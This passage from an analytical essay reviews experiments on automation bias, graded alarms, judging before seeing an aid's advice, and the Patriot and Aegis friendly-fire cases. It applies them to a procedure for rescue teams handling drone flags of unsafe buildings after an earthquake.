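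Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, ran a larger test with 60 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Everyone did mental arithmetic while deciding which containers to repair. Half had a simple alarm that showed a red light for any suspect container. The other half had a graded alarm that showed red for the 16 most suspect containers in every 100 and amber for another 52. About 88% of the graded alarm's red lights were correct, and amber meant only that the container was "possibly" faulty.

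| What participants did | Simple alarm | Graded alarm, red | Graded alarm, amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the container, when they could not check it | About 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Repaired it without checking, when they could check | 1% | 63% | Almost never |
| Checked it first, when they could | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People with the graded alarm made fewer wrong decisions when they had no option to check. When they could check, both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but those with the graded alarm completed more of the arithmetic because they skipped many checks of red lights. Wiczorek and Manzey point out that the graded alarm moved the cry-wolf effect to the amber lights rather than removing it.

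This could be dangerous for a rescue team. Suppose the drone's 270 flags in the middle district consist of 90 "probable" ones, of which 60 are true, and 180 "possible" ones, of which 30 are true. Even a "possible" flag then means a 17% chance of danger, well above the 5% threshold. If rescuers followed the two kinds as often as the participants followed red and amber lights that they could not check, the total cost would be about 670. With a simple flag that they followed 70% of the time, it would be about 830. The graded flag is better, but following every flag would bring the total down to 370. Most of the difference between 670 and 370 comes from dangerous buildings with "possible" flags that the team would enter.

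The participants lost two points for either kind of mistake, so they had less reason to follow amber lights. Rescuers might be more careful, but students deciding whether to salt imaginary roads also dismissed a stated probability of about 20% when they should have acted on it. A graded flag should therefore include an instruction as well as a likelihood.

Other tests of graded alerts are less favourable. In the flight simulation by Wickens and Colcombe, student pilots divided their attention no better with graded alerts than with simple ones. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether this was a fair test, because the alert levels showed how far away another aircraft was, not how likely a conflict was.

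*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) found that people can do worse when alarms are graded by how sure the system is. In the experiment, 18 graduate students searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons with help from a simulated detection system. The simple version labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe". The graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for bags about which the system was less sure. The system was right 70% of the time for six students, 80% for another six, and 90% for the other six.

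Students' performance did not differ significantly between the two versions when the system was 70% or 80% accurate. When it was 90% accurate, they did much better with the simple labels. If they had favoured neither answer, they would have got about 92% right with simple labels and 83% with graded ones, compared with 90% for the system alone. The uncertain labels may have encouraged students to overrule a system that was more accurate than they were.

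Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable systems and simple alarms for more reliable ones. The advice on simple alarms has some support, but no significant difference in performance supports the advice on graded alarms. Each group was very small, and weapons appeared in 30% of the bags, far more often than in real luggage. Three recruits are also missing from the final sample, and the paper explains only one of these exclusions.

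In a third version of the task, the system hid every bag it classified as safe. The students with the 90% system rated this version highest of the three, although it hid three of the 30 weapons in every 100 bags. A map that shows an emergency manager only the flagged buildings works the same way and could be equally popular.

### Judging before seeing the flag

People may think harder about a case if they have to judge it before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave advice and explained it, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

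Participants saw the advice immediately, after making their own choice, after a 30-second wait, or when they clicked a button. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two designs. For some, one of the two was working without AI.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Advice after a delay or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
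| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced the number of people who followed wrong advice, but people without AI still did far better on the meals where the advice was wrong. When the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, the reduction was no longer significant.

The designs did not improve results over all the meals either. Since people did better with them when the AI was wrong, they probably did slightly worse when it was right. A rough calculation from the averages suggests they were correct 67% of the time in those cases, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. A team that loses 19 from ignoring a true flag and 1 from following a false one would lose more than it gained from this change. It is therefore safer for a team to use its own first judgment to find dangers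 the drone missed than to dismiss the drone's flags.

Buçinca and colleagues combined the three designs in the main analysis and found no significant differences between them, so their experiment does not show that judging first works better than a 30-second wait. The participants were online workers choosing ingredients, and a wrong answer had almost no consequences for them.

### Accountability and practice with failures

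People might also check an aid more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions. In an experiment published in 2000 by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission with an automated aid. But Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they tried to make airline pilots accountable. Professional pilots, and perhaps rescuers too, may already feel accountable for their work, so telling them that they are may add little.

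Accountability can also do harm if supervisors judge a team by what happened to the building. A leader who expects blame if a flagged building collapses on the crew, but not if someone dies inside during a needless wait, will wait too often. Supervisors could instead ask whether the leader followed the rule and recorded a reason for any exception. Recording a reason takes a minute or two. Leaders may also write reasons that sound good instead of the ones that influenced them, like the pilots who "remembered" signs of an engine fire that were absent.

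More direct evidence supports training that includes failures of the aid. In an experiment published in 2008 by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 people supervised a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its advice, though still not all of it. In the later life-support experiment, students who had received a wrong diagnosis early on were also less likely to follow another one.

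Both experiments were small, and both took place soon after the training, so the effect may fade before the next earthquake. Ihsan Qazi's trial with physicians suggests that general lessons about AI may not be an adequate substitute for this training.

Instructors could train teams to respond to drone flags using photographs and inspection reports from past disasters. Trainees would decide what to do about each building and then learn what the engineers found. The examples should include dangers that drones miss, such as crushed columns under an intact roof, because trainees who see only false alarms would learn only to doubt the flags. Each type of error should also be about as common as it is in the field. If half the unflagged buildings in the exercise are dangerous, trainees may learn to distrust a drone that is usually right when it doesn't flag a building.

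### Patriot and Aegis

An organisation's rules can determine how much its members rely on a system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles and can fire without human action if their operators allow it. The Army and the Navy have used these abilities very differently.

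Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile defence system, because operators have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said training relied on rote drills instead of practice in judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed three people in total after the system misclassified coalition aircraft. In some of the incidents, the system was not in its fully automatic mode, so an operator had to confirm the engagement, and did so although the system had misidentified the target.

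The Navy gives people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. But in 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship the year before.

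These cases show that both approaches can fail, but they are weaker evidence that the Army's or Navy's rules caused the failures. Kahn and colleagues examine notorious accidents without comparing how often each system was right, and the accidents happened 15 years apart in different kinds of fighting. Some of their evidence for the Navy's approach also comes from a 1991 training manual, which cannot show what the crew of the *Vincennes* had learned by 1988.

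The Patriot incidents show that a person may approve a system's decision without checking it. A team leader who has to confirm 270 flags by pressing a button may approve them all without looking. The *Vincennes* shows the opposite danger, that people under attack may misread a correct display. A rescue team that expects the next building to be safe could misread a flag in the same way, so it should agree on a rule for acting on flags before it arrives.

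### A procedure for unresolved flags

A procedure for the drone could have five parts, with very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Part of the procedure | Support from experiments | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Take a provisional precaution at every flag | People left to choose often ignore some alarms | That a binding rule would work for rescue teams |
| State the likelihood, the reason and the image quality | Mixed results for likelihood | That the reason and the image quality help |
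| Check the building independently | Checks reduce the cry-wolf effect, and judging first reduces some errors | That a quick look at a building is accurate enough |
| Give the precaution an expiry time | None | All of it |
| Record how flags resolve, and inspect a random sample of unflagged buildings | Feedback helps people use a good aid | The size of the sample and its value |

The team should take the precaution for every flag unless people may be trapped, in which case the leader can choose partial precautions. Crews can follow this rule without believing that the building is dangerous. In the middle district, the rule leads to 180 unneeded precautions. The main argument against a fixed rule is that crews may stop obeying it after many false alarms. Pilots also have a binding rule for collision warnings, and many respond weakly. A fixed rule is also wrong where danger is very rare or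 very common, so someone has to estimate the base rate in each district and change the rule if necessary.

Each flag should state how likely the danger is and what to do about it. For example, a flag might read "17% chance of collapse risk, front wall leaning, rear not visible, stay out until checked". The likelihood must be estimated from flags that engineers have already resolved, and on the first day there may be none from this earthquake. Figures from another disaster can be badly misleading if the base rate there was different. Until local findings arrive, a range would reflect the uncertainty better than a single number.

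Giving a reason for a flag shows the team where to look, but it can also persuade people to accept the flag without looking. In the meal experiment, everyone who saw advice at once also saw an explanation for it, and they still followed 64% of the wrong advice. If a general-purpose AI model writes the reason, it may describe the photograph incorrectly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that such systems still struggled to count objects in images and reason about physical space. The message should therefore point to a place in the photograph that the team can compare with the building.

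Information about image quality matters most when there is no flag. If the drone could not see a building, the chance that it is dangerous is the district's base rate. This is 10% in the middle district, so the team should take the same precautions as at a flagged building, but only 2% in the first district, where the team can enter. However, a cautious operator might mark so many buildings "not assessed" that the survey saves little work.

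An independent check should use evidence the drone did not have. A second person looking at the same photograph of the roof may repeat the drone's mistake, while someone in the street can see a leaning wall or a cracked column. The check must rarely clear a dangerous building before it can justify lifting a precaution. Suppose a quick look clears 70% of the stable buildings that the drone flagged. For fewer than 5% of the cleared buildings to be dangerous, the check must wrongly clear no more than about 7% of the dangerous ones. If it wrongly clears 20%, one in eight cleared buildings will be dangerous, and the team should still stay out.

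Even an accurate look is worth only a few minutes. If it wrongly clears 5% of the dangerous buildings, it reduces the total loss across the 270 flags from the equivalent of 180 unneeded precautions to about 140, or by about 0.15 per flag. If an unneeded precaution causes an hour's delay, the look is worthwhile only if it takes less than about nine minutes.

Ideally, the person checking a building should not know whether the drone flagged it. The team could arrange this by sending checkers to a mix of flagged and unflagged buildings, but they would then have to treat every building as dangerous. Where this is impractical, checkers can at least write down what they see before they read the drone's reason for the flag. If someone notices a danger at an unflagged building, that should be enough to start a precaution, because an unneeded precaution does much less harm than a missed danger.

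An expiry time makes someone reconsider a precaution that might otherwise continue only because everyone has forgotten about it. When the time runs out, the team should send an engineer, survey the building again, or renew the precaution and give a reason. It should not enter the building just because the time has passed or because it has already lost days waiting. If nobody has learned anything new, a building that had a one-in-three chance of being dangerous on Monday still has that chance on Thursday.

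The time limit on precautions should depend on the number of engineers. Two engineers who each inspect 20 buildings a day need almost a week to check 270 flags. With a 24-hour limit, 230 flags would expire unresolved on the first day, and people would probably start renewing them automatically. A building's unflagged status should also expire immediately after any strong aftershock, because the photographs no longer show the building's current state. This could halt work across a district until the drone flies again, so teams might keep working under partial precautions in buildings where someone is likely to be alive.

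The last part is the log of flags and findings, including a random sample of unflagged buildings to show which ones the drone should have flagged. Manzey and colleagues similarly recommend that operators keep checking the underlying data themselves when no one can be sure that the absence of an alarm means there is no problem.

Inspecting a sample of unflagged buildings takes engineers away from flagged ones, where a visit saves more. In the middle district, inspecting 73 unflagged buildings instead of 73 flagged ones costs about 30, or 8% of the total cost of following the flags. Suppose, though, that the drone has missed 100 dangerous buildings instead of ten. Following its flags would then cost 2,080, while taking precautions everywhere would cost 810. The sample would almost certainly reveal the problem, because about ten of the 73 buildings would prove dangerous instead of one. If the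 team learned this before entering the unflagged buildings, it could switch to precautions everywhere and save 1,270. The sample is therefore worth taking if there is more than about a 2% chance that the drone has missed this many.

The strongest objection to the sample is that engineers would inspect buildings nobody suspects while people elsewhere wait for help. The team could start with the 20 random inspections it needs to estimate the base rate, about 15 of them at unflagged buildings, and do the rest after the most urgent rescues. Until then, it would know little about how many dangers the drone had missed.
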